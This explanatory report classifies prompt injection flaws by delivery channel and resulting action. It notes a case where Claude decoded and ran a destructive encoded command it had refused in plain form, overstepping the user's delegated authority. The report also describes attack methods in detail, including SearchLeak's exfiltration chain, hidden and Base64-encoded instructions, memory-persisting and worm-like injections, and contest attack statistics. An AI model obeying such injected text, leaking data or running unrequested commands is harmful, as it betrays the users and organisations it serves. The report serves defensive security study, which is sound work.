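# Prompt injection vulnerabilities classified by delivery channel and resulting action

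## What prompt injection is and how text reaches a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that ends up in the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. The result depends on the surrounding software. A chatbot may give a silly answer, while an assistant with access to a bank account may send money.

Riley Goodside posted one of the first widely shared examples on 11 September 2022. His prompt asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain trick directions and that the model must keep translating, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction in the text. The next day the programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt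 injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string, the same practice that had made SQL injection possible.

Willison named the flaw but did not discover it, as he stressed in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). The company Preamble had reported it to OpenAI four months before he named it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the first email to 3 May 2022 and says OpenAI confirmed the flaw within thirty minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May, and kept the matter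 private until 22 September. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the report. McHugh (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that Preamble called the flaw "command injection" because a user could override the model's guardrails with commands in ordinary language.

### How an application builds a context

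A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so an application must send everything the model needs with each request. The context is all the text and other input that the model receives before it produces its next output. Several people have usually written parts of it, and some may be strangers to the application's user.

A hypothetical assistant in a company's accounts department reads invoices that arrive by email, searches the company's files, keeps memories between tasks, and can pay suppliers. An employee asks it to summarise this morning's invoice from a printing firm and compare the price with the contract. The application handles the request roughly as follows.

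1. It starts the context with the system prompt, the instructions that the application's developer wrote. These might describe the assistant's job and forbid payments to unapproved suppliers. Descriptions of the available tools go in as well: each gives a name, a sentence or two on the tool's use, and the details a request must contain, such as an amount and an account number.
2. It adds memories that it saved during earlier tasks, for instance that this employee wants amounts in euros.
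3. It adds the employee's message and sends the whole to the model.
4. The model cannot open a mailbox. It outputs text, and in this case the text is a tool call, a structured request with the name of the email search tool and the search terms. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search and appends the invoice to the context.
5. The model receives the longer context and outputs another tool call, this time for the contract. The software appends the passages it finds.
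6. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an answer for the employee instead of a tool call.

A payment works the same way as a search. The model outputs the name of the payment tool, an amount and an account number. The software then transfers the money, perhaps after asking the employee to confirm.

An application of this kind, in which a model chooses and makes tool calls over several steps, is an agent. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of the cycle as

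aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, either a tool call or a message to the user, f is the model, and p is the user's original request. Trₜ₋₁, the trajectory, lists all earlier actions, each paired with the response to it. Mₜ is the agent's memory, in which Siu and colleagues include the system prompt. The sign ~ means that the model samples its output, so the same context can produce different actions on different runs. The trajectory matters most for security. An email that the assistant read at step 2 is still there at step 9, unless the application trims the trajectory, and it can affect an unrelated payment.

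Much of the outside text reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, the application searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and copies the best matches into the context. The contract search in the invoice example could work this way. The search ranking determines which passages the model reads, and the employee may never see them. An attacker's planted document can therefore reach the model without the employee choosing it, but only if the search retrieves it. McHugh calls a planted document that is never retrieved a "dud".

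The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common standard for connecting tools and data to such applications. A company makes its service available to AI assistants by running an MCP server. The application connects to the server, receives a list of tools with written descriptions, and later receives the results of any calls it makes. The descriptions and results both go into the context as text. GitHub's server, for example, lets a model read public and private code repositories, read the public issues people post about them, and propose changes. Users can combine servers freely, and Willison objects that this leaves ordinary people to work out which combinations are dangerous.

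### The formal statement

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that presents a taxonomy of injections called PIAtlas, divide the context into three parts:

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

The system prompt is s, the user's message is u, and d is a set of data segments d₁, d₂ and so on: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, messages from other agents, and memory contents. A well-behaved model follows the instructions in s and u and treats d only as material to work on. The application's code separates these three parts, but the model receives them as one long sequence and has no hard rule for keeping them separate.

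| Part of the context | In the invoice assistant | Who can write it | Place in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Job description, payment rules | The developer | s |
| Tool descriptions | What the payment tool does | The developer, or whoever runs an MCP server | s, or d for MCP |
| User's message | The request for a summary | The employee | u |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from the contract | Anyone who can edit company files | d |
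| Tool results | The invoice email | Anyone who can send the company an email | d |
| Memories | Currency preference | The application, from earlier tasks | d |

The attacker contributes a text x of k tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) from the model's vocabulary V, so x belongs to Vᵏ. Damianakis and Psounis write T(C, x) for the context after x is added. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user and puts x in u, and indirect if the attacker puts x in one of the segments of d for the application to read on someone else's behalf.

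The model then produces a response R. The attacker has an objective O, and the injection succeeds when R achieves O in a way that violates the policy in s or the original intent of u. A yes-or-no test, JUDGE(R, O), settles whether that has happened. Because the model samples its output, success is a matter of probability, and the attacker's problem is to find the x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

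Pr [ JUDGE(R, O) = true ], where R ~ LLM(T(C, x))

Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so nobody will ever compile a complete list of dangerous strings.

Text that a user pastes from someone else fits neither placement neatly. If the employee copies a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a reply, the supplier's words are in u, although the supplier is not the user. Damianakis and Psounis, who summarise several vendors' documents on which parts of a context should carry authority, put text quoted inside a user's message in the lowest tier, with web pages and tool outputs and well below the user's own words. It makes sense to follow them and count the pasted email as indirect injection, since the two kinds differ in whether the attacker is the user.

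The term "prompt injection" has come to refer more often to indirect attacks. Goodside's examples were direct, but in October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, explained prompt injection as attackers hiding instructions "in websites, emails, or other sources" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). His explanation leaves out attackers who type instructions into the chat box themselves.

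### When the same sentence is a command and when it is an attack

The success condition is defined by policy and intent, not wording. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Devil is in the Context*, using a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user has asked an agent to summarise the document, the sentence is part of the content, and the agent should at most mention it. If the user has told the agent to follow the document's instructions, the agent should send the report. A filter that inspects only the sentence cannot tell these situations apart.

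An injected instruction is text that an attacker wrote and wants the model to obey. Even in the first situation, the line may not be an injected instruction, because a colleague may have written it in good faith for human readers. If the agent then sends the report, it has malfunctioned without being attacked.

Siu and colleagues turn the same idea into a test with two conditions. An indirect injection has occurred when the instruction behind an action came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the objective the user authorised. If the user asked an agent to follow a recipe from the web, the recipe's instruction to set the oven to a certain temperature meets only the first condition. A customer's email that tells a summarising agent to send out all customer data meets both. They argue that earlier definitions counted any instruction in outside material as an injection,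 which forces a defender either to block the recipe or to let the email through.

The test is harder to run than to state because it assumes two functions, one that identifies which piece of text caused an action and another that scores whether the action serves the user's goal. Siu and colleagues call these functions oracles and use them to specify what information a defence would need, without claiming that anyone can build perfect ones.

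Read literally, the first condition also excludes instructions from a dishonest colleague with a valid login, because they come from an authenticated source. Chang and colleagues, however, count an instruction emailed by an attacker inside the organisation as injected, even if the system's policy treats the email as trustworthy. Their definition is more useful for sorting real flaws, because a policy can be wrong about whom to trust.

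According to Chang and colleagues, the authority that a user delegates to a document is limited by the task and the system's policy. In one real-world case they examine, a user asked Anthropic's Claude to follow setup instructions in a PDF. One step contained a destructive command in encoded form, which Claude decoded and ran after rejecting the plain version. The user's request to follow the instructions did not extend to that command.

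### Injection and jailbreaking

People often write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In his 2025 talk, he partly blamed the name, because someone who has never heard of SQL injection will guess that it means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaking by its goal and target, and prompt injection by its mechanism. In a jailbreak, the attacker works against the model's safety training to get content that the developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. If a translation tool outputs program code because the text it is translating contains an instruction to do so, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, since no safety rule forbids writing code. The "grandma" exploit, which wraps a forbidden request in a role-play about a grandmother,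 is a jailbreak, but it is not an injection when sent to a model with no system prompt, because there is nothing to override. Under Willison's similar test, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text.

An injected instruction may also contain a jailbreak. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the context and jailbreaking then expands what the model will do.

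*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) instead separate jailbreaking from prompt injection by the attacker's objective, which is prohibited content in jailbreaking and a hijacked task in prompt injection. Siu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for attackers who are also the users. If a customer gets a service bot to explain the company's secret pricing method, they count it as direct injection, because an internal auditor could properly ask the same question. They count getting instructions for a biological weapon as jailbreaking, even when the user is a researcher, because no one may have those instructions. McHugh notes that OWASP, a web-security organisation whose list of top risks many developers consult, described jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in the list's 2025 edition.

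The disagreement affects how people count incidents. If a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to give weapon instructions, despite a system prompt that confines it to questions about orders, the incident is both an injection and a jailbreak by Damianakis and Psounis's definitions. Siu and colleagues would call it only a jailbreak, and OWASP would call it an injection because it is a jailbreak. The definition by mechanism suits a classification based on how the text got in. It also fits the invoice assistant, where the worst outcomes involve no forbidden content. The assistant pays invoices every day, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent a payment to the wrong account.

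### Attack, instruction, weakness, vulnerability

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. This example helps to distinguish four terms.

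The hidden line is the injected instruction. The attack is the whole attempt, from writing the line to submitting the CV, whether or not it succeeds. Most attacks fail. Damianakis and Psounis collected the entries to two public prompt injection competitions, one of them against a simulated email assistant, and only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective.

The weakness is the general type of flaw that makes the attempt worthwhile. Here, the tool joins its own instructions to a stranger's text and then relies on the model's answer as though there were a firm boundary between them. David C calls this practice by developers "prompt injection", so he uses the term for a design mistake, while most researchers use it for something an attacker does. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of weaknesses.

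A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness in one product, and a separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), assigns a number to each one it lists. EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker use an email to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. A vendor can fix such a vulnerability, for instance by closing the route by which the data left, without removing the underlying weakness.

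### Two questions about every case

Chang and colleagues illustrate several of their distinctions with invoices, and their examples fit the accounts assistant well. An employee asks for a summary of an invoice that came by email. The attacker's line in the invoice could tell the assistant to

- report a total of $50 where the invoice shows $500,
- send a copy of the invoice to an outside address,
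- pay the invoice, which nobody has asked it to do,
- save a rule to its memory so that it sends out a copy of every later invoice.

Text that arrives by the same route can cause different harms. A false total misleads one reader once, but a saved rule changes the agent state and keeps working after someone deletes the email. Agent state is whatever an agent keeps between tasks, such as memories, settings and installed skills.

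The same harm can also arrive by different routes. An instruction to make an unauthorised payment could come from the employee, an invoice, a contract retrieved by file search, a tool description on a third party's MCP server, or a memory saved last month. The employee needs a login, the supplier who sends the invoice needs only an email address, and whoever plants the instruction in the contract must be able to edit company files. A check on incoming email might catch the instruction in the invoice but would miss the others.

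This report classifies each documented flaw by its delivery channel and its resulting action. The delivery channel is how the text reached the model, such as through an email, a web page or a tool description. The resulting action is what the text made the application do, from changing a sentence to making a payment or running a program. Neither determines the other, and neither depends much on how the attacker phrased the instruction.

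An injection may achieve less than the attacker intended. Chang and colleagues label their cases by what the attacker designed the text to cause, because an agent may behave differently from run to run and the label should stay the same. A vulnerability report, however, usually documents something an application did at least once, in a researcher's test if not in a real attack. Here, "resulting action" means that observed behaviour, and excludes anything the attacker intended but did not achieve.

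## Delivery through user input and outside content

Goodside's translation prompts were direct injection, since he was the user and his text was in the user's message. An instruction in a supplier's invoice is indirect, since the supplier is an outsider and the invoice reaches the model as a tool result. Both cases are easy to classify because the attacker's identity and the text's position lead to the same classification. Definitions differ on which of the two counts. McHugh goes by who the attacker is, and separates this from whether the text sits in a chat message. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, goes by position, defining an indirect injection as one whose malicious instructions are in the data or tools that the model uses while it completes the user's query. Damianakis and Psounis's formal definition combines identity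 and position, so pasted text fits neither of its placements.

### Cases that split the definitions

Pasted text is the most familiar of these cases. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection", mentions an exploit in which a website slips an instruction into text that a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT along with a question, they deliver an instruction that someone else wrote.

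An attacker can also persuade a user to enter an instruction. Greshake and colleagues imagine a post that promises an amazing answer to anyone who enters a prompt written in a language they do not know. The reader sends the prompt deliberately but does not understand it. Siu and colleagues classify an injection as indirect if the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source. Read literally, that test would not count this case as indirect, because a logged-in user sent the message.

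Some links open an assistant and fill in a prompt that the assistant acts on at once, without the user seeing the text. If the user instead pastes a link into a chat and asks the assistant to read the page, the user's message contains only an address and the instruction is on the page. Both definitions call this indirect. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a trial of this kind in which one assistant obeyed the hidden instruction and three warned the user.

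The attacker can also be the user, even when the instruction arrives in a document. For example, a student might hide a request for full marks in an essay and upload it to an automated grader.

| Case | Attacker | Position of the text | By attacker | By position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types an instruction to a shop's chatbot | The user | User's message | Direct | Direct |
| An assistant reads a stranger's email | An outsider | Tool result | Indirect | Indirect |
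| A user pastes a stranger's text | An outsider | User's message | Indirect | Direct |
| A user enters a prompt that a stranger recommended | An outsider | User's message | Indirect | Direct |
| A user clicks a link that fills in the prompt | An outsider | User's message | Indirect | Direct |
| A student hides a request in their own essay | The user | Uploaded document | Direct | Indirect |

The attacker's identity is the better basis for sorting flaws because it determines what access the attacker needs and whose data is at risk. "Direct" therefore means here that the attacker is the user, wherever the text appears. Position still matters for defence because developers can label emails and web pages as outside material, which some models are trained to give less authority, but this labelling doesn't help when text arrives marked as the user's own words.

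### SearchLeak: an instruction inside a link

Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search answers questions from a company's emails, calendars and files. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed a way to steal that data with a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), Varonis's own account, describes three flaws that worked only in combination.

The q parameter in the search page's address carries the search text. Copilot treated the contents of q as instructions as well as search terms, and the attack relied on this.

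1. The attacker wrote an instruction into the q part of a link to Microsoft's real site and sent the link by email or chat.
2. The victim clicked it. Copilot received the instruction as though the victim had typed it, and began work without waiting for confirmation.
3. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox, took the title of an email and put the title inside the web address of an image in its answer.
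4. The victim's browser tried to load the image while the answer was still appearing. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such page code into harmless text, but the safeguard ran only once the answer was complete.
5. The page allowed images only from approved sites, and Bing was one of them. The image address pointed to Bing's search-by-image feature and gave it a picture to look up on the attacker's server. Bing's servers requested the picture, and the address they requested contained the email's title.
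6. The attacker read the title in the server's log.

The victim briefly saw Copilot working and may have seen an odd answer. There was little about the link to raise suspicion because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain, which link filters tend to let through.

Taler calls the first flaw parameter-to-prompt injection. Varonis had already found it in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack named Reprompt. The other two are old kinds of web flaw: a race condition, in which a check runs too late, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request. The attacker needed the injected instruction to put the image into the answer and the other two flaws to send the title off the page.

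Varonis's example stole an email title, which can be serious when the title contains a login code. Taler's longer list of data at risk includes salary files and meeting notes, because Copilot searches with the victim's permissions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and The Next Web dates the flaw's catalogue number, CVE-2026-42824, to 4 June. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of real attacks at the time of disclosure.

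SearchLeak is indirect when classified by the attacker's identity. The instruction never passed through an email or document that Copilot retrieved, however, so a filter on retrieved content would have had nothing to inspect. The victim had to open the link, so the attack was not zero-click. If the page had filled in the search box and waited for the victim to press Enter, the victim could have read the text first.

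### Greshake and others on arrival and effect

Before 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption in February 2023, just after Microsoft connected Bing Chat to web search. They also listed the ways an instruction can reach a model separately from the harms it can cause, so their paper is an early version of a classification by channel and action.

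They describe four methods of injection:

- In passive injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere and waits for the application to retrieve it, for example from a website or a code repository.
- In active injection, the attacker sends it, typically in an email that an assistant or spam filter will process.
- In user-driven injection, the attacker tricks the user into entering it.
- In hidden injection, the attacker disguises it or splits it into stages, so that a short first instruction makes the model fetch a longer one.

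The last item fits badly with the others because a hidden instruction still has to arrive through a web page, an email or the user. An attacker can combine hiding with any of the first three methods. Passive and active delivery are also hard to separate, since someone has to send an email, but an assistant may retrieve it months later through an ordinary search.

Greshake and colleagues took their six threats from older classifications of cyberattacks. They tested the threats on Bing Chat, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and on their own applications built with OpenAI's models. Their own applications had search, email and memory tools that returned only prepared content. For Bing Chat, the researchers put instructions in invisible comments on a local web page and opened the page beside Bing's browser sidebar, so the public could not encounter them.

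- **Information gathering:** Bing Chat drew a user, played by a researcher as a journalist, into giving a name, then offered a link with the name encoded in it. The instruction asked it to persuade the user without raising suspicion and left the method open.
- **Fraud:** Bing Chat announced that the user had won a gift card and needed to verify an account.
- **Malware:** Bing Chat worked malicious links into its answers. In a home-made application, an email assistant looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the attacker's email, so that the instruction could spread like a computer worm.
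- **Intrusion:** A home-made application fetched fresh orders from the attacker's server. In another test the model saved the instruction to memory and followed it again after a reset.
- **Manipulated content:** Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and on another page's instruction it avoided the New York Times as a source.
- **Availability:** Bing Chat got stuck on long background tasks, or ran searches with garbled words and returned useless results.

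Bing Chat at the time ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but it followed such prompts when they came from a web page. Microsoft had apparently applied its filter only to user input.

Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks are possible but did not report success rates, though they noted that their prompts often worked on the first try. Their attack on GitHub Copilot was fragile and much less effective inside larger programs. In some tests, they assumed that the injected instruction had already reached the model and studied only its effects. This is a reasonable way to isolate those effects, but it leaves most combinations of delivery method and threat untested.

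### The outside-content channels

Attackers choose a channel based on what they can write to. Whether the attack works depends on what causes the application to read the injected material, and whether the user is likely to notice depends on how much of that material they see.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What makes the application read it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | A request for a summary, a matching search or automatic sorting | The message, if they open it |
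| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | A question about the schedule | The event's title, and its description if they open it |
| Web page | The site's operator and anyone who can post there | A search, a pasted link or a browser sidebar | The displayed page or only the answer |
| Uploaded document | Its author and later editors | The user's upload | The document as it looks on screen |
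| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | A passage that resembles the question | Often only the answer |
| Code repository | Contributors and, for issues on public projects, usually anyone with an account | A request to work on the code or an issue | The issue, or whichever files they open |
| Image or audio | Whoever made or altered the file | Any of the routes above | The picture or sound, perhaps without noticing the instruction |

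Email and calendars are designed to accept content from strangers. An attacker can also make that content more likely to be retrieved. McHugh notes that in EchoLeak, one long email repeated its instructions under headings on many topics so that a search on any of them might bring it up. He also mentions an attack in which a calendar invitation led an assistant to operate smart-home devices.

Either a user or software selects the documents given to a model. In David C's example, a recruiter uploads a CV on purpose and could read it first. Search software selects passages from a shared drive, but an attacker usually needs permission to edit the drive.

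In code repositories, an injected instruction may reach the victim indirectly. Greshake and colleagues put one in a comment inside a software package. When a programmer opened the package in an editor, GitHub Copilot could use the comment as context for its suggestions. Automated tests do not catch such comments because they have no effect when the program runs.

Images and audio are better thought of as formats than as delivery channels, because an image still reaches the application through an email, a web page or an upload. They matter because, as McHugh points out, a text-only filter doesn't examine them. The early evidence is thin. Greshake and colleagues had "some success" steering a small model with an image, but had no access to a version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

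### Email: the LLMail-Inject competition

The most detailed figures on email come from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a simulated email assistant and held a public contest in which 839 participants attacked it with emails. A simulated user made a fixed, harmless request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages. A participant won if their email made the assistant send a confirmation message to a particular address.

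The contest had four levels. In the first two, the model read the two or ten most recent emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, the assistant searched for emails on a topic and kept the ten best matches, so the attacker's email had to be among them. In the fourth level, the attacker also had to get the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. Each level came with different defences and one of two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which conditions each attempt had met, but could not see the model's answers.

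Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 they made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues followed the first phase's submissions through each stage:

| Stage | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Sent | 371,000 |
| Email reached the model | 362,000 |
| Defences did not detect it | 180,000 |
| Assistant also called the email tool | 7,200 |
| Address was also correct | 6,100 |
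| Content was also correct | 3,000 |

Fewer than 1% succeeded. Over the whole contest, 1.4% of distinct prompts succeeded, or about 3,000. Damianakis and Psounis's figure of about 2% covers this contest and another.

These percentages are a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker. There was no penalty for a failed attempt, so participants made many. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier, a program that flags suspicious wording, needed an average of 89 earlier attempts, while those that beat a language model acting as judge needed 506. At the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got past the classifier, and 17% got past all the defences combined.

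The defences also hide how often the model itself followed the injected instructions. They flagged another 183,000 submissions, and in 21,400 of those the assistant had sent exactly the message the attack called for. Adding these to the 3,000 gives about 6.6% of all submissions, although participants would have written different emails without detectors to evade.

Many of the emails look like office correspondence. In one successful entry, a colleague complains that the boss is shouting, begs for the confirmation and offers pizza and beer in return. The classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the first-phase emails that triggered the tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute this to how closely such attacks resemble normal messages, which also contain many requests.

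Newer models are less vulnerable, but the old emails still work on some of them. When the researchers replayed attacks from the contest, GPT-4o made the unauthorised tool call 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, and GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting about 23%. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new attacks from a summary of the successful techniques, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), written for the security company Gray Swan, reports on a later contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

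### Web pages: what people have planted

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections that people had put on websites outside contests. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Most articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches, labelling similar ones in groups and inspecting the unclear ones individually.

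The 12,075 confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million, and those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisers. Only 2% came from comments and similar posts, so strangers planting commands on other people's pages account for a small share of the injections found so far.

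Results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The most common type of instruction is meant to spoil the output of whatever system reads the page, for instance by telling it to produce random numbers. Thousands of others forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or tell any AI reader to reveal itself by including a certain word. About 1,500 promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets.

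Many of these lines are not attacks in the sense used so far. A site owner who asks AI systems not to copy a biography is stating a wish about their own page, even if the request is worded like an injection. The total of 12,075 therefore overstates the number of attacks. It also leaves out injections with unusual wording, in most other languages or on pages behind a login, because the search only covered known phrases.

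Google searched Common Crawl too, and published the results as *AI threats in the wild* in April 2026. Its researchers matched phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, advertising, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of malicious instructions to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious instructions looked like experiments by individual site owners and did not use the better techniques researchers had already published.

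Between November 2025 and February 2026, Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32%. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. The scan used Common Crawl, which skips sites that require a login, so it left out most social media.

Some injections show signs of organisation. The security firm Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as evidence of shared tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases, though site owners may be copying a popular line from each other. A case reported in July shows a clearer criminal purpose. The security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's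 (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

### Cover and concealment

The pizza email was disguised as a plausible plea from a colleague, and all of its text was visible. In another attack, an uploaded CV contains an instruction in white text on a white background, so the CV serves as the cover and the text colour conceals the instruction. McHugh's component model records the delivery channel, cover and concealment separately, which helps because an attacker can change one and keep the others.

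The text that disguises an injected instruction may have to match a search as well as look innocent. Some LLMail-Inject teams used the subject line to make their email more relevant to the simulated user's question, while others put the instruction in the subject line and an ordinary message in the body.

Prompt injections on the web are usually hidden from human readers. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of them in places that browsers never display, such as comments, page metadata and the headers that a server sends ahead of a page. Headers alone held 7,887. Of the 4,608 injections in the page proper, 2,703 were invisible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, and only 236 were visible. Most of the rest were no longer there. The invisible text was usually nearly the same colour as the background, behind another element, or outside the visible part of the page.

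Hiding text from a person can make it more conspicuous to a model that reads the page's HTML. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. The HTML shows that a passage is a comment or has a style that hides it, and converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the hidden line looks like any other sentence. With the full server response the rate was only 0.2%, partly because a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly when the input was too long for the model.

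Encoding hides an instruction from filters as well as from people. Greshake and colleagues encoded an instruction in Base64, a standard way to represent data as letters and digits, and Bing Chat decoded and followed it. They predicted that attackers would move on to encryption once models could run programs. In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* described such an attack, in which xAI's Grok decrypted the attacker's instructions in its own workspace and leaked users' chat histories.

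### What changes when only the delivery varies

A direct test of the delivery channel's effect would put the same instruction into different channels and keep everything else fixed. A few studies from 2026 come close to this.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models produce industrial paperwork, such as safety summaries, from supplied documents. In some runs they hid a malicious instruction at a random point in the document, and in others they added it to the end of the prompt. Over 3,000 trials, the instruction succeeded 57.0% of the time when it was in the document and 73.2% when it was in the prompt. They call the document method "passive" and the prompt method "active", but Greshake and colleagues used "active" for sending an email, which would count as outside content.

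The gap is consistent with models giving more weight to text in the user's position. However, the instruction in the prompt also came last, and models may give more weight to the most recent text. LLMail-Inject gives some reason to doubt that explanation, since GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack at the first level, where the attacker's email came at the end. But that level also had the shortest context, so the comparison does not rule it out.

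*Silent Egress* (2026) found that the position of injected instructions within a web page made almost no difference. It tested instructions in the page's body, title, metadata and links, with 30 runs for each, on an agent built on a small Qwen model. The agent sent data to the attacker in every run for the body, title and links, and in 96.7% of runs for the metadata. Because these rates are so close to the maximum, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between positions, and a stronger model might show one.

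Timing seems to matter more. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a small study of agents that use several tools in a row, found that the odds of a successful injection fell to roughly a third of their previous value with each additional step before the agent encountered the instruction. An instruction in the first email an agent opens may therefore be more dangerous than the same instruction in the third file. None of these studies tested the same instruction in different channels, such as an email and a repository issue, so the relative danger of those channels remains unmeasured.

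## Delivery through stored and trusted sources

The invoice assistant receives emails from colleagues and strangers through the same medium, but the company may want it to handle them differently, for example by acting on requests from internal addresses and only summarising mail from outside. A trust label is the status that a system's policy gives to a source. Chang and colleagues keep this label separate from the medium because any medium can be labelled trusted or untrusted. One system may trust a memory, an installed skill or another agent's message, while another system may not. An email from an honest colleague's account can still be dangerous when it is labelled trusted, since an attacker may have taken over the account.

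Trust labels can also vary within a single page or window. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a defence for agents that operate a computer, treats a shopping site's own buttons and field labels as trusted, but not the customer reviews and advertisements beside them. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) treats a terminal window as trusted until a command prints content there that the user did not write, such as a downloaded file.

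### Authority tiers

Damianakis and Psounis's summary of vendors' documents ranks the whole context by authority in six tiers, with pasted text in the lowest. The summary is not an official standard.

| Authority | Parts of the context |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Hard rules and safety training from the model's maker |
| Full | The platform's system prompt |
| High | The developer's prompt and tool descriptions, except those from MCP servers |
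| Medium | The user's message and custom settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's earlier answers and working notes |
| None | Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from sub-agents, MCP tool descriptions, automatically extracted memories, text quoted in a user's message |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, text with less authority must not by default override an instruction with more authority, however official the text sounds.

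Vendors disagree about how much to trust the model's own earlier output, which the model may have written because of instructions in an attacker's email. In August 2026 Willison described research in which an attacker gets a model to think about sending data out, then feeds that reasoning to another model. Models appear much more likely to follow instructions in reasoning than the same instructions elsewhere, so in practice this text can have far more influence than its place in the table suggests.

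Tool descriptions are also hard to classify, because a model may receive a developer's own descriptions and an outside company's in one list. The developer's descriptions rank high in trust, but the MCP standard treats descriptions as untrusted by default, since an outside company may have written them.

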